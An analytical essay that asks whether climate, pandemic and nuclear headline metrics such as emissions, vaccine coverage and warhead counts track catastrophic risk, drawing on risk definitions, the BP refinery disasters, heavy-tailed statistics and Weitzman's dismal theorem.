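# Do climate, pandemic and nuclear headline numbers track catastrophic risk?

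## What it means for a number to track catastrophic risk

Headline metrics are the numbers that governments, journalists and campaigners most often use in public to describe how a field is doing. For climate change, these are greenhouse gas emissions and the average temperature of the planet; for infectious disease, case counts and vaccine coverage; and for nuclear weapons, the number of warheads in the world. Catastrophic risk is narrower. It combines the chance of an event that kills a large share of humanity, or does comparable lasting damage, with how bad that event would be. A headline metric can be accurate and useful for many purposes but still track catastrophic risk poorly.

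*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. The total was still falling, but only because Russia and the United States were dismantling retired warheads. About 9,745 warheads were available for use, roughly 130 more than the estimate for a year earlier, though part of that rise came from a reassessment of Russian forces. In AFP's *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn*, SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, said that nuclear dangers were rising even though the number of weapons was lower. Neither count is enough to tell whether he is right. A retired warhead awaiting dismantlement adds almost nothing to the chance of a war next year, which is a reason to prefer the count of usable warheads, but adding 130 usable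 warheads to some 9,600 may not raise that chance much either.

This question also matters for AI safety, which people often say is worse off than the older fields because it has no such numbers. If the older fields' numbers track catastrophic risk only loosely, lacking them is a smaller disadvantage than people claim.

### From cause to loss

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) distinguish risk from hazard. A hazard is a source of danger, and risk includes the likelihood that it will cause actual harm. The ocean is the same hazard to someone in a rowboat as to a passenger on the Queen Elizabeth, but the risk is much greater in the rowboat. They write this as risk = hazard ÷ safeguards, which also means that adding safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero.

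*The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020), a guidance document for Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) authors, defines the risk from climate impacts as the result of interaction between a hazard, the exposure of people and ecosystems to it, and their vulnerability to it. It tells authors not to write "flood risk" when they mean only that floods have become more frequent or more intense. Authors who hold society constant in an assessment have to say so, because social and economic change can affect whether a risk grows or shrinks, as well as its size. If floods become more frequent while a town moves off its flood plain, the risk may well shrink even though the hazard has grown.

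Catastrophic risk can be described as a chain that runs from cause to hazard, then to exposure and vulnerability, and finally to loss. The headline metrics measure different links in this chain. Emissions are a cause. Global temperature is part of the hazard, and so is the warhead total, since a warhead harms nobody until someone uses it. Vaccine coverage affects vulnerability, and case counts measure loss that has already begun.

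An outcome metric is a count of the harm itself, such as deaths. A proxy is something people measure because they cannot measure the thing of interest directly. The same number can be both. Measles deaths are an outcome metric for measles but a proxy for the chance of a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions of people, and possibly a poor one, since a new pathogen may be unrelated to measles. Every headline metric is a proxy for catastrophic risk, including those that count real deaths, because nobody can count the deaths from a catastrophe that has not happened.

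### Risk as a sum over outcomes

Engineers usually define risk as expected loss, and TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an online textbook, gives the formula for a single scenario: the probability of the event multiplied by the damage it would do. With several possible outcomes one does this for each and adds the results:

Risk = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₖdₖ

where p is the probability of an outcome in a given year and d is the loss if it occurs. Kaplan and Garrick dislike this definition. Multiplying the two quantities makes a rare disaster equal to a common nuisance whenever the products happen to match, and they regard these as clearly different things. In their own account a risk is the full list of scenarios, each with its probability and its consequence, and a single number is "not a big enough concept" to convey it. One can keep the sum and still meet most of their objection by leaving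 the list in view, with the catastrophic outcomes on a line of their own. The numbers below are invented.

| Outcome in a given year | Deaths if it happens | Chance before | Chance after | Expected deaths before | Expected deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary disaster | 1 million | 50% | 20% | 500,000 | 200,000 |
| Severe disaster | 10 million | 1% | 1% | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Catastrophe | 1 billion | 0.01% | 0.02% | 100,000 | 200,000 |
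| Total | | | | 700,000 | 500,000 |

Expected deaths fall by more than a quarter even though the chance of catastrophe doubles. Recorded deaths fall by half, from an average of 600,000 a year before the change to 300,000 after it, because almost every year passes without a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe had risen fivefold instead, expected deaths would have risen to 800,000, but recorded deaths would still have halved. Averaging is therefore only part of the problem. An average of past years usually leaves out the catastrophe entirely, whereas a true average counts it at its proper weight, which can be most of the total when the distribution has a heavy tail (that is, when extreme outcomes are likely enough to dominate the average loss).

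Something similar happened on a much smaller scale at BP's Texas City oil refinery, where an explosion on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured more than 170. According to Insurance Journal (2012), contract workers had just returned from a lunch celebrating the site's excellent personal injury record. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker, then examined the company's five American refineries. In a summary statement quoted by CBS News, the panel said BP had greatly reduced personal injuries but had mistaken this for a sign of acceptable process safety, meaning the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions. A U.S. Department of Energy advisory (2007) described the result as a false sense of confidence.

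The regulator had relied on much the same number. In Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, Don Holmstrom of the US Chemical Safety Board said that federal inspectors concentrated on sites with high injury rates, and that this had reduced attention to rarer and far worse accidents. The inspectors had made one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, although the refinery had a history of fatal accidents. Five years after the explosion there, company officials flew to the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, in part to commend the crew for having no lost-time injuries, and the rig exploded that same day.

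These cases have a selection problem, because investigators study refineries that blew up and rarely report on the ones with good injury records that didn't. The cases therefore show that a count of everyday harm can fall while the danger of disaster is serious, but they don't show how often this happens.

### The four tests

Whether a number tracks catastrophic risk is really several questions, and a number may do well on one of them and badly on another.

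A number passes the test of direction if it moves the same way as the risk. For nuclear arsenals, this is hard to establish. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, argues that analysts often do not know whether a proposed measure, including arms reduction, would on balance raise or lower the risk. Smaller arsenals would make the worst possible war less destructive. But deterrence works through fear of that war, and leaders who fear it less may take more chances. In the formula, d falls but p may rise, so a lower warhead count does not show whether their product has fallen.

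A number is sensitive if large changes in the risk show up in it when they happen. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the standard hard case. Scouras reports that President Kennedy afterwards put the chance of the Soviets going to war at between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at up to 1 in 100 when he looked back 26 years later. Even Bundy's figure is high for a crisis that lasted days, yet an annual count of warheads would hardly have changed. The Doomsday Clock, a symbolic clock that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has set since 1947 to express how close the world is to nuclear war, also failed to reflect the crisis, which fell in a period when the clock showed the danger declining.

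Tracking catastrophic risk also depends on coverage, meaning whether the number includes the main routes to catastrophe. A critic of the Reactor Safety Study, an American analysis of nuclear power accidents, objected that any list of scenarios is finite and that the ones to worry about are those the analysts never thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accept this criticism of the method and propose adding an "other" category with its own probability. The evidence for estimating that probability always includes the fact that nothing in the category has happened yet. They also reply that the alternatives to nuclear power would need risk analyses with the same gap, so incompleteness alone cannot settle the choice between them. Similarly, a headline metric with poor coverage may still be the best one available. But it has no "other" category, and readers seldom add one. The warhead total, for instance,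 does not include a bomb that terrorists might build from stolen material.

The last test is whether anyone has validated the number by checking it against outcomes. Investigators could compare injury rates at BP's refineries with an actual explosion, and they found the metric inadequate. Such a comparison is mostly unavailable for a nuclear war or a pandemic on a scale nobody has seen.

### Why validation is hard for rare events

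Surgeons face a modest version of the problem when a team reports a complication rate of zero because none of its patients suffered a particular disaster. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) reminds surgeons of a rule that Hanley published in 1983. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. The paper applies the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major blood vessel injury. Depending on the series, the data still allowed a rate as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

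If the chance of the event in one year is p, the chance of a year without it is 1 − p, and the chance of n such years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which n years without the event would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, which makes n about 81 and the upper limit about 3.7% a year. Yearly chances of 0.1% and 3% are both consistent with this record. The probability of 81 years without nuclear use is about 92% at the lower rate and 8% at the higher, so the record favours the lower rate by a factor of about eleven. Over a century, 0.1% a year compounds to a chance of roughly one in ten, and 3% a year to about 95%. Bringing the upper limit down to 0.1% would require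 a record of 3,000 years without nuclear use.

A headline metric is even harder to validate, because we have to show that the risk changed when the number did. Suppose a treaty cut nuclear arsenals and thereby halved the yearly chance of nuclear war from 1% to 0.5%. The probability of twenty years without a nuclear war would be about 90%, compared with about 82% if the treaty had not changed the risk. Twenty years without a nuclear war is the most likely outcome in both cases, so nobody could tell from it whether the risk had fallen along with the arsenals.

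The rule also assumes that trials are independent, which is more plausible for patients than for years. If the danger varies from year to year, as it plainly did around 1962, the limit applies roughly to the average over the whole period, and applying it to future years assumes that they will resemble that average. A period without accidents can also affect later risk. The BP panel warned that such a period is not necessarily a sign that all is well and may breed complacency, as people forget how their safeguards are supposed to work.

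An upper limit is also not an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using a 95% bound in later decisions, in an effort to be conservative, may backfire. It recommends using all the available information and carrying the full uncertainty forward. Kaplan and Garrick similarly hold that when data are scarce, there is nothing to use except probability, a word they reserve for a state of knowledge. They use "frequency" only for the results of repeated trials.

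For nuclear war, the other information includes crises, close calls and specialists' judgement, but opinions still differ widely. Scouras cites Martin Hellman's estimate that the chance of a crisis like the Cuban one leading to nuclear use is between 2 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 per year, which is below the limit of 3.7%. He also describes a 2005 survey in which Senator Richard Lugar's office asked for the probability of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The 79 replies ranged from 0 to 100%, with an odd cluster between 50 and 59%. A yearly chance of 3.7% compounds to about 31% over a decade, so the long record without an attack is evidence against the estimates in that cluster, unless those respondents believed that the danger had grown or had terrorists in mind.

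## The case for trusting the headline numbers

Expert estimates of the chance of a nuclear attack differ so widely that it is easy to see why people would rather rely on things they can count. The case for relying on a headline number requires some reason to expect more danger when the number moves one way and less when it moves the other, but the number need not equal catastrophic risk or even stay in proportion to it. Climate scientists, epidemiologists and arms control specialists can each offer such a reason.

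### Cumulative emissions and the carbon budget

The case for climate is physical, because the warming that carbon dioxide causes is almost proportional to the total amount people have ever emitted. The IPCC's 2021 assessment of the physical science gives a best estimate of 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C ("likely" means a probability of at least two in three). A tonne emitted decades ago counts about as much as a tonne emitted this year, so a running total is enough to estimate the warming. By the end of 2019 the total was about 2,390 billion tonnes, which at 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion gives 1.08 °C. The IPCC's estimate of actual warming by the 2010s was 1.07 °C. The match is partly luck, because methane and other gases have added warming while aerosols, fine particles that mostly reflect sunlight, have offset some of it.

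The annual figure in the news adds to this cumulative total. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects that fossil emissions will fall by about 0.4% this year, but that total emissions, which include deforestation and other land use, will rise to a record 43.3 billion tonnes. A year at that level adds roughly 0.02 °C of warming. The fall in fossil emissions avoids less than a ten-thousandth of a degree, and the range in Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) includes a small rise. The planet could keep warming through decades of falling annual emissions, because temperature stabilises only when net emissions reach zero. The physical argument therefore supports using cumulative emissions much more than it supports using the annual figure.

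If warming follows cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, a limit on warming implies a limit on those emissions. The carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit while keeping warming below a chosen level with a chosen probability. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) calculates this budget for 1.5 °C. Human-caused warming averaged 1.24 °C over 2016–2025, and the paper projects another 0.10 °C from other pollutants, which leaves 0.16 °C for carbon dioxide. Dividing by 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes gives about 360 billion tonnes from the middle of that decade. Subtracting the 213 billion tonnes emitted since then and 7 billion for feedbacks such as thawing permafrost leaves about 140 billion tonnes, using these rounded figures. The published estimate, for an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C, is 130 billion tonnes from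 the start of 2026, or a little over three years of current emissions.

The remaining carbon budget can look unreliable. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* notes that the estimate did not change over the past year, even though the world emitted about 42 billion tonnes, because human-caused warming had risen less than scientists expected. The Global Carbon Project's figure, published in November, is 150 billion tonnes. Forster and colleagues add that success or failure in cutting other pollutants could change their estimate by around 200 billion tonnes either way, which is more than the whole budget.

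But the budget for 1.5 °C is now a small difference between large quantities, so small revisions to them change it a lot. The gap between 130 and 150 billion tonnes corresponds to about 0.01 °C. For catastrophic risk, the range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C matters far more. There is up to a one-in-three chance that the true value lies outside that range, and how far outside depends partly on climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

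### The reasons for concern

Temperature is a hazard, so defenders of the climate numbers also need a link from temperature to harm. The IPCC's "reasons for concern", which date from 2001, are five broad categories of risk. Each appears as a vertical bar beside a scale of global warming, and the bar changes colour as the risk goes from undetectable to moderate, high and very high. The colours gave the diagrams the nickname "burning embers". As Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, explain, experts judge individually where each change of level falls, then share their judgements and discuss them, over several rounds. More than 110 authors contributed to the 2022 set, according to the Met Office's *Reasons for concern*, which gives these ranges:

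| Reason for concern | Risk becomes high | Risk becomes very high |
|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems | Already under way | 1.2–2.0 °C |
| Extreme weather events | 1.0–1.5 °C | 1.8–2.5 °C |
| Uneven distribution of impacts | 1.5–2.0 °C | 2.0–3.5 °C |
| Global aggregate impacts | 1.5–2.5 °C | 2.5–4.5 °C |
| Large-scale singular events | 1.5–2.5 °C | 2.5–4.0 °C |

The last row, which is the closest to catastrophic risk, covers abrupt or irreversible changes such as the collapse of an ice sheet or the loss of the Amazon forest, many of which involve tipping elements. Temperature does well on the test of direction, because the judged risk rises with it in every row. The IPCC also has high confidence, in its physical science assessment, that unlikely outcomes with very large impacts become more probable as the world warms.

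Temperature is a less reliable measure of how dangerous a given amount of warming is. In 2018 the IPCC put the transition to very high risk from large-scale singular events above 5 °C. In 2022 it put that transition between 2.5 and 4 °C, with low confidence. Marbaix and colleagues report that several of the judgements moved by about 1 °C between the fifth and sixth assessments, roughly ten times as much as revisions to the temperature record. Someone comparing a future at 2 °C with one at 3 °C can be fairly sure which is worse, but much less sure how bad either would be. "Very high" risk also falls short of catastrophe as defined here, since the IPCC uses the label mainly for irreversible damage and the limits of adaptation. The diagrams cannot show that temperature is a good proxy for risk, because the experts had to place every risk on a temperature scale.

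The physical half of the argument would fail if each further tonne of emissions caused markedly more warming than the last, which decades of temperature records would eventually show. The other half would fail if danger depended mostly on something other than temperature. The IPCC reports something close to this for the period to 2040, when climate-related risks depend more on changes in vulnerability and exposure than on differences in hazard between emissions scenarios. From 2010 to 2020, mortality from floods, droughts and storms was 15 times higher in highly vulnerable regions than in the least vulnerable ones. The scenarios diverge much further later in the century, and temperature is a better guide to danger then.

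### Vaccine coverage and the herd immunity threshold

Vaccine coverage has a more exact link to danger than temperature does, though the danger is narrower. Epidemiologists write R₀ for the average number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune. If a share p of the population is immune and people mix evenly, only 1 − p of those whom a case would have infected can still catch the disease, so each case infects R₀(1 − p) others. An epidemic shrinks when this is less than one:

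R₀(1 − p) < 1, so p > 1 − 1/R₀

The right-hand side is the herd immunity threshold. Epidemiologists usually put R₀ for measles at 12 to 18, which gives a threshold of about 92% (1 − 1/12) to 94% (1 − 1/18).

Near the threshold, small changes in immunity have large effects on the size of an outbreak, which makes the share of people immune a very sensitive measure of this particular risk. If R₀ is 15 and 95% of people are immune, each case infects 0.75 others on average, and a single imported case leads to an average of 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + …, or four cases in all. With 94% immune, the average is ten cases. With 92% immune, each case infects 1.2 others, and an outbreak that takes hold can grow until too few people are left to infect.

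Coverage is still a proxy for immunity. Two doses of measles vaccine protect about 97% of recipients, so reaching the threshold through vaccination alone takes coverage of roughly 95 to 97%. The threshold also assumes that people mix evenly, which matters more. In a country with 95% immunity, a school where only 70% of pupils are immune could still have an outbreak in which each case at first infects four or five others. Coverage by district or school would reveal this risk better than a national average, which would miss it, but the same threshold applies at both levels.

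Measles outbreaks, unlike nuclear wars, are also common enough for epidemiologists to test the theory of herd immunity. Sustained epidemics in evenly mixed populations with immunity well above the threshold would refute it. The argument does not extend to a new disease, for which R₀ is uncertain and there may be no vaccine.

### Counting warheads under New START

Arms control treaties count warheads and launchers partly because the other side can check them. Missile silos, submarines and bombers are large and visible to satellites. Warheads are small and easy to hide in a building, but inspectors can count those on a missile. The New START treaty, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each re-entry vehicle on a deployed missile, the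 cone that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere, counted as one warhead. Each deployed bomber also counted as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry.

According to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty*, each side could inspect declared sites up to 18 times a year. The two countries also exchanged data twice a year and notified each other of launches. At a missile base, inspectors could choose a missile and count its re-entry vehicles, which were covered to hide their design. A small sample is enough to catch large-scale cheating. If a fifth of a country's missiles carried more warheads than it had declared, and inspectors checked ten at random, they would have an 89% chance of finding at least one. If only one missile in fifty carried extra warheads, the chance would be about 18%, but a violation that small would hardly change the size of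 a possible attack.

That size is the second reason for counting. A country cannot launch warheads it does not have, and the treaty's limit on spare launchers made it harder to add to the deployed force quickly. But the cap was looser than it looked, because the two countries could nearly double their deployed arsenals by fully loading every missile and bomber. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that the United States has up to 800 nuclear weapons available for its bombers, including hundreds stored at the bases, where crews could load them within days or weeks. New START therefore limited the largest attack possible at short notice, while the limit over months or years is the larger military stockpile, which includes all usable warheads.

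Supporters also see cuts as a signal of restraint. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* says that arms control agreements, at their best, provide predictability and help countries avoid dangerous and costly buildups. Washington and Moscow planned their new weapons on the assumption that neither would exceed the treaty's limits. A Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) fact sheet credits successive treaties with helping to reduce the world total from 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 now, though the end of the Cold War would probably have brought some of that reduction anyway. American and Russian restraint did not persuade China to limit its own arsenal, which it is enlarging, and it rejects numerical limits.

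New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement, and Kristensen and Korda say this removed official data on American and Russian deployments from public debate. Most of that information had already stopped coming. Inspections ceased during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation and halted its data exchanges, after which the United States did the same. American officials could still judge from satellites and other intelligence that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" in 2024, but the public has to rely on estimates. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, while Kristensen and Korda think it is perhaps closer to 4,400. That difference of about 200 is larger than the rise of 130 they report in the whole world's usable warheads.

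The verification argument applies to only part of the headline number. The treaty's limits covered 3,100 warheads, less than a third of the world's usable total, and nobody has inspected the rest under any comparable agreement. Evidence of a large hidden force would undermine the claim that the warhead count sets an upper limit on the size of an attack. The claim that the treaty restrained Russia and the United States can now be tested too. If the two countries keep their deployed forces near the old limits for years without a treaty, the limits probably reflected restraint more than they produced it. A rapid buildup would support the claim, unless it had another cause, such as China's expansion.

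### Acting on a rough number

All these metrics can also be defended on practical grounds, because a rough number that people can act on is better than a precise one that nobody can collect. New START, for example, counted each bomber as one warhead. American bombers have not carried nuclear weapons on alert since the early 1990s, so inspectors usually had no loaded weapons to count. The rule was inaccurate, but both governments could apply it and check that the other had done so. Similarly, a health ministry can count vaccine doses every month, whereas measuring immunity directly would take blood tests on a large sample of people. Nobody can measure the chance of nuclear war precisely, and a treaty cannot limit each side to a probability.

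This argument holds if the actions that improve the metric also reduce the risk, or at least do not increase it, even when the metric is a poor estimate. Cases in which people improved the number and neglected the danger would count against it, as the investigators of BP's refineries found with injury rates. A few such cases would not settle the matter for climate, disease or nuclear weapons, but a regular pattern would, especially if people had passed over a better measure they could have collected.

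## The case that the headline numbers miss the worst outcomes

A rough number is safe to act on only while it rises and falls with the danger. A headline metric can fail to do this in four ways: it can average over places or weapons that differ, hide a threshold, track common events rather than extreme ones, or leave out a cause.

The easiest problem to see is that a single figure hides variation. National vaccine coverage can look safe while one district is open to an outbreak, and the warhead total counts a bomb in a depot the same as a warhead on a missile ready to launch within minutes. Weitzman (2009) points out in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that average warming of 10 to 20 °C would mean much larger increases in particular places and seasons.

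A threshold is a problem mainly when nobody knows where it is. Epidemiologists can calculate the herd immunity threshold for measles, so vaccination coverage shows roughly how close a country is to it. Nobody can say as precisely how close an ice sheet is to collapse, and global temperature could pass the critical point without any visible jump. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), the economist William Nordhaus lists the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Amazon forest and the monsoons among the systems that might change abruptly, and adds that economists had done little work on them.

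Emissions figures count the carbon that people release but not the carbon that warming may release from permafrost and the seabed. The carbon budget for 1.5 °C allows 7 billion tonnes for such feedbacks, but Weitzman worried about far larger releases at higher temperatures.

Better data could in principle fix all three of these problems, but it helps much less when a metric tracks common events, because of how averages behave when losses have a heavy tail.

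### Heavy tails and the average loss

The standard example of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, which the economist Vilfredo Pareto used to describe wealth. The chance that a loss X is greater than some size x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)ᵃ

where m is the smallest loss the distribution covers and a sets how quickly large losses become rare. Doubling x always divides the chance by 2ᵃ, however large x already is. If a is greater than 1, the average loss is am/(a − 1), and losses above x make up a share (m/x)ᵃ⁻¹ of it. This share falls more slowly than the chance does, because the rarer losses are also larger.

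Suppose that a is 1.1, which is close to the value that *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives for the fortunes of the richest Americans. The chance of an event at least 1,000 times the minimum is then about 1 in 2,000, yet such events carry about half of the expected loss. The result depends heavily on a:

| a | Average loss, as a multiple of m | Chance of a loss above 1,000m | Share of expected loss above 1,000m |
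|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11 | 1 in 2,000 | 50% |
| 1.2 | 6 | 1 in 4,000 | 25% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1 in 32,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

If a is 1.1 and one event happens every year, a century of records has a 95% chance of containing no event above 1,000m. The average event size in such a record is expected to be about 5.5m, half the true average. If events above 1,000m became twice as likely, the expected loss would rise by half, but the chance of a century without one would fall only from 95% to 90%. A long run of ordinary data is therefore a poor guide to the average, and an even worse guide to whether it has changed. Taleb (2018) calculates in *How Much Data Do You Need?* that when a is about 1.14, an average needs over a billion more observations to settle than it would under a normal distribution (the bell curve).

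When a is 1 or less, the average is infinite. Any real record has a finite average, but it can vary enormously between records. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* puts a at about 0.8 for the intensity of 119 wars between 1816 and 1980, measured as battle deaths relative to the population of the warring countries. It also notes that power laws, which include the Pareto distribution, are only one of several models that may fit such skewed data.

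### Deaths in past pandemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected estimates for 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The average death toll is 4.9 million, but the median is only 76,000. The Black Death killed about 137 million people, nearly 40% of the total. Adding the Plague of Justinian, the 1918 influenza and HIV/AIDS brings the share to 82%.

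No epidemic can kill more people than are alive, so the true average must be finite. Cirillo and Taleb allow for this by transforming the data so that the limit, 7.7 billion deaths, moves out to infinity while the recorded death tolls hardly change. They then use extreme value theory, which models the largest observations separately from the rest, to fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the 25 or so epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths. This distribution has the same kind of tail as the simple one. Its tail parameter, 1/a, is 1.62, so a is about 0.62. After converting back to the original scale, they estimate an average of 7 million deaths per epidemic instead of 4.9 million.

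Many of the older death tolls are little better than guesses. Cirillo and Taleb therefore made 10,000 copies of the data in which every figure varied at random by up to 20%, and another 10,000 from which they dropped between one and seven epidemics. The estimate of the tail parameter, a, consistently stayed below 1. These checks address unreliable records but not the small number of very large epidemics. The standard error on a is 0.52, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.4 to 1.7. They concede in a footnote that more data might lead to a finite average even without the cap.

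*Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) fits the same epidemics with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve and the average is finite. It fits the data equally well. Artificial data drawn from it produce the same graphs that Cirillo and Taleb took as signs of an infinite average. A power law fits as well as the log-normal only for the 21 largest epidemics, and the estimate of a keeps rising as the cut-off rises, as expected if the log-normal were correct.

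Whichever of the two distributions one chooses, catastrophic epidemics account for a large share of expected deaths. In a simple Pareto distribution with a = 0.62, running from 200,000 to 8 billion deaths, about one epidemic in 225 kills more than a tenth of humanity, and these epidemics account for about 60% of expected deaths. In Corral's log-normal, also cut off at 8 billion, epidemics of that size account for about half. Its average is about 11 million deaths, more than twice the average in the historical record.

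Both calculations extend a curve well beyond the largest death toll on record, and both treat ancient and modern epidemics as draws from one distribution. By Cirillo and Taleb's figures, the Black Death killed about 35% of the people then alive and the Plague of Justinian about 29%, but no epidemic since has killed more than about 3%. Medicine may have made extreme death tolls less likely, though air travel or engineered pathogens may have made them more likely again, and we can't determine the net effect from fourteenth-century data.

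Ordinary disease data can hide a heavy tail. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) observes that death totals have a heavy tail but the growth rates behind them do not. Two outbreaks that each start from one case and grow continuously at 10% and 12% a day would reach about four and five cases after two weeks, too small a difference for any surveillance system to notice. After 100 days, if nothing slowed them, they would reach about 22,000 and 163,000 cases.

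### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Nobody has a list of past climate catastrophes to fit a curve to, so the Harvard economist Weitzman argued from theory. His "dismal theorem" concerns cost-benefit analysis, in which economists weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the expected harm from climate change. He considers how much people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the distant future.

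His model has two periods, the present and a time roughly two centuries away. Consumption today is 1, and future consumption, C, is what remains after climate damage. In the simplest version, the logarithm of C, written y = ln C, falls in proportion to warming. An extra unit of consumption is worth C⁻ʳ, where r measures aversion to risk. If r is 2, it is worth four times as much as today to people who have lost half their consumption, and 10,000 times as much to people who have lost 99% of it.

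The crucial assumption is that people do not know the spread of possible outcomes, which stands in for climate sensitivity. They have to infer it from n observations and a prior belief that very large spreads are unlikely but never impossible.

If people knew the spread and y followed a bell curve, disastrously low values of y would be rare enough to keep the expected value of the extra unit finite. Because they don't know it, they have to average over every spread that is consistent with the evidence. Averaging bell curves of different widths in this way produces a Student-t distribution, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has heavier tails. Far out, its density f(y) shrinks like |y|⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᵏ⁾, where k reflects the strength of the prior belief. As y falls, however, the value of an extra unit grows exponentially, because C⁻ʳ is the same as e⁻ʳʸ. Leaving discounting aside, the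 expected value is

E = ∫ e⁻ʳʸ f(y) dy

An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the integral is infinite. More observations make the tail lighter, but no finite number of them makes the integral finite. Discounting the future doesn't either, because it only multiplies the integral by a positive number.

Weitzman then makes the answer finite by setting a floor under consumption. The floor depends on λ, the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower risk of its own destruction. λ resembles the "value of a statistical life" that economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. When r is 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ), so a λ of 100 puts it at about 1% of present consumption. Under the theorem, the expected value of the extra unit grows without limit as λ grows, for any n and k.

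Much therefore depends on λ, which nobody knows how to measure. Weitzman calculates that if λ is 1,000, people should be willing to give up about 83% of their consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If λ is 100, the figure is about 33%. He thought climate change was such a case because he put the chance of eventual warming above 10 °C at around 5%, though he called that estimate a crude guess with no basis in hard science.

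### What survives the replies

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), Nordhaus agreed that the choice of distribution matters but argued that the theorem's conditions are too limited to cover a wide range of uncertain situations. His 2010 paper explains his objections in more detail.

One condition for the infinite result is that the utility function, the formula for how much consumption is worth to people, treats zero consumption as infinitely bad. Nordhaus argues that Weitzman's original function would have the world pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in a number written as 1 followed by a million zeros. Real societies accept a tiny risk of ruin when preventing it is extremely expensive.

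The theorem also requires losses to be unbounded, with a sufficiently heavy tail. Nordhaus argues that ice-core records limit climate sensitivity to about 12 °C, and he cites a proof by Costello and colleagues that such a limit removes the infinity. He also examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than half occurred in about 1% of cases, but the tail was too light for the theorem to apply. He calculates that with a Pareto exponent of 3, r would have to be at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

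The output data are weak evidence about a global catastrophe. Each country's output collapsed while other countries could still trade with it and send aid. The estimated exponent drops from 4.2 for all disasters to 2.4 for the very worst, and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. The objection to the utility function is stronger, because it does not depend on data from beyond human experience.

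Nordhaus also notes that the theorem contains no policies. If no available policy could prevent the very worst outcomes, they would not affect the choice between policies, however much they added to the expected loss.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, accepted that the infinity is easy to remove. But the answer then depends on where the analyst puts the limit, and nobody has good grounds for choosing one limit over another. He added that Nordhaus used the same kind of utility function in his own climate models. Weitzman wanted economists to keep using cost-benefit analysis, but to show how much their results changed with different assumptions about the extremes.

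If the loss is deaths among people now alive, it cannot exceed about 8 billion, so the expected loss is finite. That settles part of this dispute, but the pandemic calculations above include that cap and still put half or more of the expected deaths in epidemics that kill over a tenth of humanity. The cap is so far above the losses people ordinarily see that those losses are still a poor guide to the expected loss.

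Nordhaus distinguishes "strong" from "weak" tail dominance. Under strong tail dominance, the best policy keeps changing as analysts include rarer and rarer events. A city planning for earthquakes would move its buildings 200 metres from the fault, then 400, then 1,000, without ever settling on a distance. Under weak tail dominance, the best policy settles, but rare events still have a large effect on it. Nordhaus found no convincing case of strong tail dominance in climate change, and the replies leave little reason to believe in an infinite expected loss. The case against the headline numbers depends only on weak tail dominance, which the record of past epidemics supports under either distribution.

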